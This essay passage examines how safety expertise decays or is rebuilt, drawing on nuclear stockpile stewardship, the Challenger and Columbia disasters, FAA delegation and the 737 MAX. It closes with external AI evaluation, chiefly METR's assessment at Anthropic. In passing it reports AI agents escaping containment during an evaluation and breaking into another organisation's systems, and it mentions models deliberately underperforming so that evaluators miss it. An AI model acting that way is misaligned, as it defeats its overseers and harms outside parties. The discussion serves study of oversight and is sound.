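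Suppose an inspector finds that a part in an old weapon has changed colour. An engineer knows how the material ages and how hard the part would be to replace, while a designer knows whether the change could affect performance. They have to decide together, so each needs a sense of how much evidence the other will want and which objections are firm. When weapons were still tested, they had to decide before a fixed test date in Nevada, and the explosion sometimes showed who had been right. Without tests, they need another way to settle disagreements. Interactional expertise, here the ability to talk fluently with designers about their work, helps, but an engineer may have it and still not know how to get a decision out of them.

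These changes weaken the prediction that knowledge would simply drain away, but they are weaker evidence that the new knowledge is as good as the old. The shift to surveillance is evidence that the laboratories adapted, but an engineer who is excellent at finding changes in a weapon may still depend on someone else to say which are dangerous. If transactional knowledge depends on particular groups being used to dealing with each other, a reorganisation could also destroy it without anybody leaving, a danger that MacKenzie and Spinardi's focus on retirement could miss.

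### Did the judgement survive?

In Gusterson's view, junior designers served their apprenticeship by working on nuclear tests, and the laboratory used the tests to decide whose judgement counted. He thinks Livermore found new ways of doing both under stewardship. At Los Alamos, senior designers set up a two-year course for novices, who wrote a thesis and defended it before the senior designers. According to McNamara, the lecturers mixed technical lessons with stories of designers' triumphs and embarrassing failures.

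The laboratories also archived documents and filmed retiring experts. McNamara doubted that this preserved much knowledge, because a memo written to prepare for a test loses much of its meaning once nobody is preparing for one. She watched a retired expert annotate data from the 1980s. The expert explained that someone without test experience might not know what had distorted the data. McNamara thought it mattered more that newcomers were taking responsibility for real weapons alongside older colleagues. Nearly fourteen years after the last test, she found the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy", even though many of the most experienced people had gone.

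But her evidence for this is that the programmes kept their funding and recruits, and that nobody openly challenged their credibility. We would expect this if judgement had survived, but also if it had been lost, as the designers feared, and confidence had remained. The same doubt applies to Gusterson's later visit, when the designers told him they were confident because experiments agreed with the codes and because they agreed with each other. Their agreement with each other is weak evidence if they all learned from the same codes.

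The stewardship programme's National Ignition Facility at Livermore, which uses a giant laser to produce fusion, provided a partial check. Its former director had predicted that by late 2012 it would reach ignition, releasing more energy than the laser put in. It missed that date, and a government report said that its shots were producing less energy than the codes predicted. It reached ignition in December 2022, after ten more years of experiments. The codes had misled people about conditions they had not tested, much as the older designers had warned, but repeated failure then helped them improve. Laser fusion is not a weapon, so this is only indirect evidence about the judgement used to certify weapons.

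People who want a larger weapons programme still think there is a gap in designers' judgement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank that also calls for faster production of warhead components, recommends more experimental work so that inexperienced designers can develop judgement.

Weapons manufacturing is a more direct case of rebuilding. Time reports that the United States let a highly skilled workforce dwindle and is now resuming weapons production after three decades, having spent about $5 billion on ageing facilities. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says that detailed records from a closed factory in Colorado help its staff make better decisions, but it also stresses mentorship for lessons that manuals do not contain. That spending is a poor measure of the lost knowledge, since much of the money went on buildings and equipment.

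### Decay, rebuilding and replacement

Knowledge seems most likely to decay when people can learn it only through the practice that has stopped, and when the experts leave before anyone else has gone through the whole process. The loss is hard to notice if the organisation keeps producing the same output, as the laboratories kept issuing certificates. Recovery should be harder still if the surrounding institutions are lost too. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of unmaking a whole system of materials, skills and organisations.

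Capable people can rebuild lost expertise when they have resources, know that the task can be done and can tell when they have succeeded. The Soviet team met all these conditions. Expertise is replaced rather than rebuilt when the work itself changes and people become expert at the new version, as in stockpile surveillance. They may then be excellent at the new work but still unable to answer an old question.

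These findings apply to AI safety only by analogy. A developer might disband the team that assesses its models before release and move the members to product groups. As long as they stay at the company, most of their individual skills survive, and they can still spot an odd test record. The company is more likely to lose their transactional knowledge, such as whom to call in the group that trains the models and what evidence would persuade that person to delay a launch. A new team could relearn this, but perhaps only during a real dispute about a release.

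Abandoning a method carries a different risk, which is that people come to trust its replacement too much. Suppose assessors used to read hundreds of full records of what a model did, and the company replaces this with an automated grader that scores each record. The first users know where the grader goes wrong because they have read many records themselves. A few years later, most of the staff have only ever seen scores, like the young designers with their codes. The 1958 halt suggests that this misplaced trust could build up in as little as three years, even with some of the experts still around.

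AI developers have an advantage here, because checking an automated grader costs far less than a nuclear test and no treaty forbids it. Assessors could keep reading a random sample of records each month and compare their verdicts with the grader's scores. This would keep the skill in use and show where the grader errs. But the assessors would get weaker feedback than the old designers got from nuclear tests, since a person reading the records can also miss a model that is deliberately underperforming.

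The analogy is also less exact because AI models change within months, while a weapon could sit in the stockpile for decades, so a designer's knowledge of it stayed relevant for a whole career. Some of what a disbanded AI team knew about particular models would soon have been out of date anyway, but its more general habits, such as asking what a test could have missed, should last longer. A manager who calls an old method obsolete may therefore be right. Before dropping the method, the company can look for evidence by running it and its replacement on the same models and having people who know the old method examine the cases where the two disagree.

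## How safety warnings lose their meaning inside an organisation

Nuclear weapons designers had no new nuclear tests to learn from after 1992, but NASA's engineers got new evidence after almost every space shuttle flight. Ships recovered the two rocket boosters from the sea, and engineers took them apart and inspected the seals. The people who understood the seals were still in their jobs, and they wrote down what they found. Yet over about five years, they and their managers came to accept more and more damage to the seals. On 28 January 1986 a seal on the shuttle Challenger failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

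The seals were O-rings, rubber loops about a quarter of an inch thick that closed the joints in each booster. Every joint had a primary ring and a secondary one as backup. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to squeeze the joint tighter. A test in 1977 showed that the pressure instead bent the metal parts apart, so a ring had to spring back quickly to keep the gap closed, which rubber does more slowly when it is cold. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the project.

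### From misconduct to mistake

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident in 1986 because she wanted an example of an organisation breaking rules to reach its goals. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) seemed to have found one. NASA was under pressure to keep to its launch schedule, and its managers had repeatedly waived a restriction on launching and had gone ahead with the launch despite engineers' objections.

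In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes working from over 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60% of the interviewees had never testified to the Commission. In the thirteenth month, she checked three of the most controversial apparent rule violations against NASA's written procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules, so she discarded her hypothesis and started again.

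An outsider could misread NASA's safety terms. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint" because of seal damage, then waived it for six flights in a row. Members of the Commission were angry because they took "waive" to mean "ignore". According to Vaughan, a launch constraint required an extra review before each flight, and a waiver was the signed document that allowed an exception after that review.

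### How damage became acceptable

Vaughan then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985 and found a repeated sequence. Engineers discovered damage after a flight and flagged it as a possible danger. They analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. If it came back safely, the decision became a precedent for accepting similar damage. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, meaning that people gradually come to see departures from their original expectations as normal.

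The designers had originally expected no hot gas to touch the rings at all. The Commission's history of the joint shows how far the standard moved:

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | How NASA justified flying again |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | A primary ring had lost 0.053 inches to hot gas | Reviews for the next flight did not consider it |
| February 1984 | Two primary rings had eroded | Analysis put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory |
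| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, hot gas had passed primary rings and heated a secondary ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had lost 0.032 inches | Engineers blamed a leak check that had missed a bad seal, and raised the pressure of the check |

The 1984 justification was real engineering, though its margin was only about 5%. On the April 1985 flight, damage in a joint at the booster's nozzle was nearly double the supposed worst case, which had been calculated on the assumption that the primary ring would seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that engineers should then have started to doubt the similar analysis for the joints between the booster's main sections. He replied that the stronger leak check would catch a bad seal in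 future.

The engineers knew that the stronger check blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and that hot gas could then reach them. The joints between sections showed damage on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half the missions after their check went up to the higher pressure in 1984.

A run of safe flights is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth flight. By the formula used earlier for failed break-in attempts, a shuttle that fails on average once in 25 flights has about a 38% chance (0.96²⁴) of completing its first 24 safely.

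### Three causes

Vaughan attributes the drift to three causes working together. In the first, which she calls the production of culture, each precedent strengthened a shared belief that the rings were safe enough. Managers did not force this belief on the engineers; those who opposed the last launch had themselves described the risk as acceptable in earlier charts.

Vaughan's second cause, the culture of production, is the pressure that kept launches going. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget, and the agency's leaders sped up the launch schedule to protect its funding. Engineers were used to trading safety against cost and time. One manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints, because a booster sank if its parachutes failed, and that was expensive. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said.

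The third is structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides its work keeps people from seeing how serious a danger is, even if nobody is hiding it. Everyone concerned knew about the ring damage, but the evidence was easy to discount. Several flights without damage might follow a bad one, or the cause might look unlikely to recur, and once damage became frequent it seemed routine. NASA's outside safety panels visited only occasionally and depended on its engineers to tell them what was serious.

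### From eighteen pages to one

Before each launch, the boosters went through a series of reviews that began with the contractor and ended at NASA headquarters. Vaughan found that engineers at the lowest level brought thick packages of charts and argued for whole days. By the top review, the charts had shrunk to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes.

The Commission's records show how one warning disappeared as it moved up to NASA headquarters. After the cold launch of January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C), Mulloy asked Thiokol for a full history of the damage. Its engineers reported that low temperature made hot gas more likely to get past a ring, and that the next flight could behave the same way. Mulloy took an 18-page briefing that included this warning to the next level at Marshall. At the headquarters review on 21 February, a single chart replaced the briefing, and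 it did not mention temperature. The chart described the risk as acceptable because the exposure was short and there was a backup ring, even though NASA had officially stopped treating the secondary ring as a dependable backup in December 1982.

Someone could easily leave the problem out of a briefing without meaning to hide it. Thiokol had described the cold as the worst temperature change in Florida's history, so whoever shortened the briefing may have thought it irrelevant to the next launch. Deciding which details to keep takes assurance judgement, and the people best able to decide may be several levels further down the organisation. An executive who sees only the final page also can't tell a risk that everyone thinks is small from one that engineers argued about all day.

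The launch constraint disappeared through routine paperwork. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems. A Thiokol engineer requested closure of the O-ring problem although nobody had fixed it. He later said he did it "because I was asked to do it". Marshall's staff recorded the problem as closed, which Mulloy called an error, and the constraint did not come up in the reviews for Challenger's last flight.

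### When "catastrophe" is a category

In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned a vice-president of his company that a failure in one of the joints between the shuttle's booster sections would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan argues that "catastrophe", which sounds dramatic to an outsider, was a routine bureaucratic term to insiders. NASA ranked each of the shuttle's 60,000 parts by what would happen if it failed, and more than 700 were in the same category as the booster joints. "Acceptable risk" was equally routine, because NASA's procedures put it on the risk assessments for every part. People who were really worried said instead that they might have "a bad day".

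Vaughan needed years of reading and many conversations with insiders to learn this language, a case of acquiring interactional expertise. A new safety officer would have had to learn it too. In learning which alarming words to ignore, she would probably also have come to believe that the risks behind them were normal.

However, Boisjoly's memo was stronger than Vaughan suggests. He also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which was not routine language. Three weeks later, the vice-president announced a task force on the seals. The warning therefore led to more study, but the flights continued. By October, the task force had so little support that another Thiokol manager opened a report on it with the word "HELP!".

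### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the Florida launch site to fall well below freezing overnight. Thiokol's engineers, speaking to NASA by telephone and using faxed charts, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F, their lowest temperature on any previous flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected to creating a new launch rule the night before a launch. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, took about thirty, and came back recommending launch.

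Boisjoly had argued largely from what he had seen. After the cold flight of January 1985, he found thick black soot between the rings, which suggested to him that cold had slowed the seal. Someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F (24°C) had also let soot through, and he answered that there had been much less of it. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he knew only that the cold was "away from goodness".

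NASA had used calculations to justify accepting the earlier damage, so an objection without numbers looked weak. The test results were mixed. In a Thiokol bench test, a ring at 50°F (10°C) had not regained contact with the metal after ten minutes. In two other tests, a ring had sealed at 30°F (−1°C), though not in a real joint. Boisjoly's best evidence was also close to what Collins calls ostensive knowledge, which people convey by showing. During the private discussion, he showed Thiokol's managers photographs of the soot, but NASA's managers were not on the line.

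The engineers also had to prove that the booster would fail, which nobody could have done because the shuttle had never flown in such cold. Robert Lund, the vice-president who had received Boisjoly's memo, testified that Thiokol normally had to show that a booster was ready to fly. That night, he said, it was looking for proof of the opposite, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work".

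But they could have quantified some of the worry by counting flights with and without damage. The managers compared temperatures only among flights with damage, and saw no pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found that all four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below had damage, against three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the results. The Commission also counted only damage to the joints between sections, the type that failed. If nozzle joints are included, its table shows damage or overheating on ten of the 20 warmer flights, and the chance rises to about one in eleven. So the count would have strengthened Boisjoly's case but not proved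 it.

Mulloy's superior decided not to report the dispute to the officials above Marshall. Challenger took off with its rings at about 31°F (−1°C). The launch director later testified that if he had known of the 53°F recommendation, he would not have launched below that temperature.

### Mistake or misconduct?

The Commission concluded that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that Thiokol had reversed its advice to please a major customer. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the repeated launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan disagrees, because the engineers had analysed the damage and believed their analysis. In her view, they made a terrible mistake while conforming to NASA's rules and culture.

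She has good evidence that hindsight affected the Commission's account. The Commission had three months to do its work. Of the 15 working engineers on the call, it heard testimony only from the seven who had opposed the launch. It also examined risk charts only for the boosters, so it missed how ordinary the phrase "acceptable risk" was.

Vaughan's statement that nobody violated any rules goes too far. The Commission cites a NASA requirement that launch constraints be reported to the level above Marshall, and they were not. Vaughan also accuses the Commission of misrepresenting a 1977 memo in which the NASA engineer Leon Ray called "no change" to the design unacceptable, rather than the design itself. But the Commission's chapter on the joint reports that memo correctly. It also describes a 1979 memo, written by Ray and signed by a colleague, calling Thiokol's defence of the design "completely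 unacceptable". Vaughan's interviewees accepted her account, except for Boisjoly, who complained, "You make us sound like puppets." Their agreement is weak support, because she explained what they had done as an honest mistake, which was kinder to them than other explanations.

*An Accident of History*, by the historian Peter Galison, describes a similar tension in air-crash reports between blaming a single critical act and blaming causes spread across a whole organisation. The choice of explanation affects the remedy. If a few managers behaved badly, NASA could replace them, but if Vaughan is right, their successors would drift in the same way. Both explanations can be partly true, since the organisation's structure made the drift likely but one manager could still have stopped the launch by telephoning his superiors.

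### What recurred with Columbia

In her 1996 book on Challenger, Vaughan warned that budget pressure had returned and that few of the leaders who had learned from the accident remained. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged its left wing during launch. NASA had continued flying even though foam had also struck the shuttle on earlier flights.

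The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a "pattern of acceptance" at NASA of the foam problems without sufficient engineering justification, while the safety staff who should have challenged it stayed silent. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's conclusion that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam".

The recurrence supports Vaughan's claim that replacing people was not enough. However, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she largely wrote the report's eighth chapter, which set out the historical causes, so this is not independent confirmation. The long acceptance of foam strikes is better evidence for her theory than the crash, since many theories would predict that a risky vehicle will eventually crash again.

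### Evidence and analogy in AI

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's idea to companies building frontier AI. It argues that the mechanisms behind Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes are also at work in AI: commercial pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakening independent oversight. For example, when a model passes its evaluations and nothing terrible follows its release, people take this as proof that both the model and the evaluations are sound.

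They offer an analogy, as they acknowledge, and no direct evidence that normalization is happening. Safety researchers have resigned publicly and companies have revised their safety policies, but both could also happen at organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. Some of their claims also have little support. They write that people arguing for caution at AI developers now bear the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers did, but three of the four works they cite for this date from 2014 to 2018 and so cannot describe recent release decisions.

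Barkett and colleagues also cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and broke into another organisation's systems. This is a serious warning, but on Vaughan's account, the evidence of normalization would come from how the company treated the next such incident.

They propose comparing successive versions of the companies' safety policies as a better test. Changes should follow new safety information if the companies are learning, but policies should loosen after competitive events if they are normalising risk. The test would be informative but rough, because a competitive event such as a rival's new model can also bring new safety information. It would also miss the internal assessments of individual models, which are the closest equivalent to the records where Vaughan found normalisation at NASA.

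Suppose an assessor notices that 11 of 100 break-in attempts stopped oddly early, and spends two pages of her report on them. The summary for her manager mentions that some attempts ended early for unclear reasons, and the slide for the release meeting reads "no successes in 100 attempts, risk acceptable". When the next model does the same thing, its assessors report that the behaviour is consistent with the previous model. A developer could look for this pattern by tracing each doubt in old evaluation reports through the summaries to the release decision, but this would miss doubts that nobody wrote down.

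## How regulators rely on judgement they do not have

An outside regulator has no launch schedule to keep, but it can offer only limited protection against the kind of drift that happened at NASA if it depends on the engineers it oversees. NASA's outside safety panels relied on the agency's own engineers to tell them which problems were serious, and regulators of other complex machines are in much the same position. The sociologist John Downer studied how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, approves new airliner designs. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) argues that FAA staff cannot judge an aircraft directly because they lack the tacit knowledge of the engineers who build it, so they judge the engineers instead.

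### Firing birds into an engine

Downer's example is one of the simpler tests a new jet engine has to pass, in which testers run the engine at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The FAA can wreck only a limited number of expensive engines, so it tries to make each test represent the worst possible strike, and somebody has to decide what that would be.

The birds must hit the engine where it is most vulnerable. In most modern engines the main concern is stress on the front edge of a fan blade. But a heavier or faster bird can shift the danger to the root of the blade, and some blades may twist far enough to strike the next one. Engineers therefore have to predict how the engine would break before they can design the test.

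Experts also disagree about how fast the bird should be going in the test. The FAA chose 200 knots, roughly an airliner's speed at take-off and landing, when most strikes happen. Critics pointed out that aircraft may fly at up to 250 knots below 10,000 feet, and wanted the test to use that speed. The FAA replied that a faster test would be less severe, because 200 knots gives the worst combination of how much bird each blade slices off and the angle of impact. The Air Line Pilots Association doubted that anyone had proved this.

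More experiments could narrow some of these disagreements. But each experiment would use up engines to decide one setting of the bird test, which is a small part of certifying an engine, and the engine is only one part of an aircraft.

Testing also takes too long to demonstrate the reliability regulators require, whatever settings are chosen. Regulators commonly require a critical part to run for an average of a billion hours between failures. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) points out that a single part would have to run for over 114,000 years to demonstrate this. Engineers get round the problem by fitting a spare, which is called redundancy. If two parts fail independently, each with probability p during a flight, the chance of losing both is p², or one in 100 million when p = 0.0001.

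The claim that a part and its spare fail independently rests on a judgement that is easy to miss. If each has a one in ten thousand chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a hundred million. But suppose one failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the spare, such as a leak that soaks both parts. The chance of losing both is then about one in a million, a hundred times higher, and testing each part separately would not reveal this.

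Airliners are nevertheless about as reliable as the calculations predict. Downer argues that this is because the industry really relies on experience in service. Manufacturers build many nearly identical aircraft and change their designs slowly, so they learn from how earlier ones performed. He doubts that nuclear regulators can do the same, since reactors are few and their designs vary.

### Borrowing the manufacturer's engineers

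The FAA relies on designees to fill the gap in its knowledge. These are employees of the manufacturer whom it authorises to assess aircraft on its behalf. They usually have 15 to 20 years' experience, hold key technical positions and work on the aircraft they assess. The manufacturer pays and usually nominates them. In the system Downer describes, the FAA then selects, trains and oversees them.

In principle, designees handle routine checks while FAA staff write the standards, design the tests and make the final decision. This division broke down as aircraft became more complex. A 1989 internal review found that the FAA had delegated nearly all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because its staff did not know the system well enough to contribute usefully to the test requirements. The number of designees per FAA certification employee rose from about three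 in 1980 to eleven in 1992. In 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that designees were doing 90 to 95% of the regulatory work.

Downer thinks that the FAA would have to delegate even with an unlimited budget. The ratio of designees to FAA staff does not prove this on its own, because a shortage of money would also raise it. Designees cost the agency little, and their number more than quadrupled over those twelve years while FAA certification staff grew by only 31%. Better evidence is that the ratio passed 30 to 1 in some of the sections that handle the most complex systems. Even there, some of the ignorance may have been avoidable. When auditors checked the training records of 90 certification engineers for a 2004 report, they found that 43% had received little or no technical training that directly supported their work.

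### Judging the people who judge the aircraft

Downer calls the FAA's approach second-order regulation, in which the regulator judges the people who assess a technology instead of the technology itself. Designees have an obvious reason to favour their employer, but they know the aircraft much better than the FAA, which is accountable to the public. The FAA therefore vouches for the designees and relies on their assessment of the aircraft.

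In Collins's terms, the regulators have interactional expertise in aircraft design. They also hear the industry's gossip through the designees, including who is careful and which designs worry people. An engineer told Downer that deciding whom to trust was "a totally social question without a single technically redeeming aspect". A regulator at Britain's Ministry of Defence described finding groups "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine" in the same organisation as others fit for safety-critical work.

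These interviews show that regulators rely on reputation, but Downer does not test whether reputation is reliable by comparing what the FAA thought of particular designees with how their aircraft later performed. An engineer might earn a good reputation by being easy to work with. A regulator who trusts insiders also tends to adopt their view of what the problem is. About 80% of American airline accidents are survivable, meaning that the impact alone need not kill, and campaigners have long asked for smoke hoods and backward-facing seats. Downer argues that the FAA struggles to make the case for these measures because it defines a safe aircraft as one that does not crash.

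### Captured or on the same side

Economists and lawyers at the University of Chicago developed the theory of regulatory capture in the 1970s. They argued that powerful industries gradually come to dominate their regulators, often because the regulators depend on them for information. The FAA's designees, industry employees who do certification work on its behalf, look like a clear example. One FAA veteran said of the industry, "they really own the FAA".

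Official reviews of the designee system have mostly dismissed this worry, reasoning that manufacturers also want their aircraft to be safe. A crash is public, its victims may include influential people, and passengers remember the model. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled options to buy the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, few bought its successor, and the manufacturer eventually merged with Boeing.

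Downer finds this defence credible but incomplete. Manufacturers sometimes stake the whole company on a new design, which could affect how much risk they accept, and an engineer who helped build a system is poorly placed to judge it impartially. If shared interests were enough, certification would be unnecessary. But he thinks the argument matters little, because the FAA would depend on the manufacturers' knowledge however it organised the relationship.

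### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, a wrong reading from one sensor led a flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so it lacked even simple redundancy.

Under an arrangement that Boeing adopted in 2009, the FAA gave up some of its power to choose the Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Boeing selected these employees, and they reported to its managers. The FAA now mostly supervised the organisation that oversaw them, so it had less of the personal knowledge that second-order regulation depends on.

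An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. This fits Downer's argument, but much of what the FAA did not know was simple. During development, Boeing gave MCAS about four times as much control over the aircraft's tail and extended it to low speeds. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change while key certification engineers did not, a case of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Those engineers could have understood the change without years of experience in Boeing's design office if someone had told them about it.

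The House transportation committee's investigation, which its Democratic majority published in September 2020, gives more support to the charge of capture. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. The committee also described FAA managers siding with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, for example over protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. Those specialists knew enough to object, so a lack of expertise cannot explain the outcome.

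Boeing did share the regulator's interest in safety, since the crashes cost it around $20 billion. But it had also promised one airline $1 million off each MAX if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down anything new in the aircraft. A manufacturer can sincerely want to avoid crashes and still underestimate the chance of one when a higher estimate would be expensive.

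Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but restored some of the direct relationship between the FAA and the people who assess aircraft on its behalf. The FAA must now approve the individuals a manufacturer selects and give them advisers at the agency. The law also prohibits managers from interfering with them and requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. In 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation less likely, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions. Congress evidently agreed with Downer that the FAA needed the manufacturers' engineers, but the panel's finding shows that it is hard to protect those engineers from their employers.

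### METR inside Anthropic

AI evaluators are trying to work more closely with the companies they assess without becoming their employees. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They wanted to know how much faster the company was improving its models, and how much of the speedup came from AI doing research. If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, outsiders have less time to notice a danger before the next model arrives.

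*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered: measurements of the different stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts of a future model's results and interviews with staff. METR did about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each let METR use their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot on a different question.

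METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. Part of the evidence was that a score combining many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

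That range shows how much depended on judging which evidence to count. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this very little weight, because a researcher who writes an experiment in an hour may still wait days for it to run. METR's team did not entirely agree on its main conclusion.

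Readers cannot weigh the same evidence themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table describing what it had left out.

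Anthropic's reason for withholding such details is plausible, since they probably would help competitors, and some people think that faster AI development is itself dangerous. But withholding them means that the public, like the FAA, has to judge the assessors because it cannot judge the evidence. The public also lacks the industry gossip that helps the FAA decide whom to trust. METR at least acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. The FAA's head was less candid after a 1996 crash, when he told the Senate that there was "no gray area" in calling an airline safe.

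### What access revealed about the August report

METR's companion review shows what an outsider can learn from seeing the full version of a company's report. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and gave METR a private version. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

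The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about this point. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

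In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published both documents on 5 November. Cotra notes that in the same week, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra read METR's assessment as meaning that the company had already crossed it.

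In May, METR (2026) had already said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. Public criticism like this is some evidence that METR's evaluators had not simply adopted the company's view, but it is limited because nobody outside can tell whether the redacted material would have justified stronger criticism.

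### Closeness and independence

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was bringing evaluators closer still by giving a METR team the kind of access an employee has. It said that evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can mislead, and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team received company equipment and a workspace, while Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions.

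Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared evaluators such as METR to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Midway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. A bank could not cancel part of an official inspection. METR also admitted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

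METR also had only two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, whereas certifying an airliner takes hundreds of people several years. But METR was answering a much narrower question, and its team has since grown.

The evidence on METR's independence is more mixed. METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. It disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. One member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. These ties could make evaluators reluctant to embarrass friends or a future employer, but evaluators also learn through them which results the company's own researchers distrust. The FAA gets similar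 information from designees and runs a similar risk.

### Evaluators from government

Governments could avoid some of these conflicts by employing the evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, has competed for technical staff by paying an allowance on top of the normal civil-service salary, and some of its senior researchers came from AI companies. Its advertisements have offered packages of up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for a civil servant but well below what leading developers can offer, so the institute has to rely partly on people who want to do public work. It also depends on developers agreeing to share their models.

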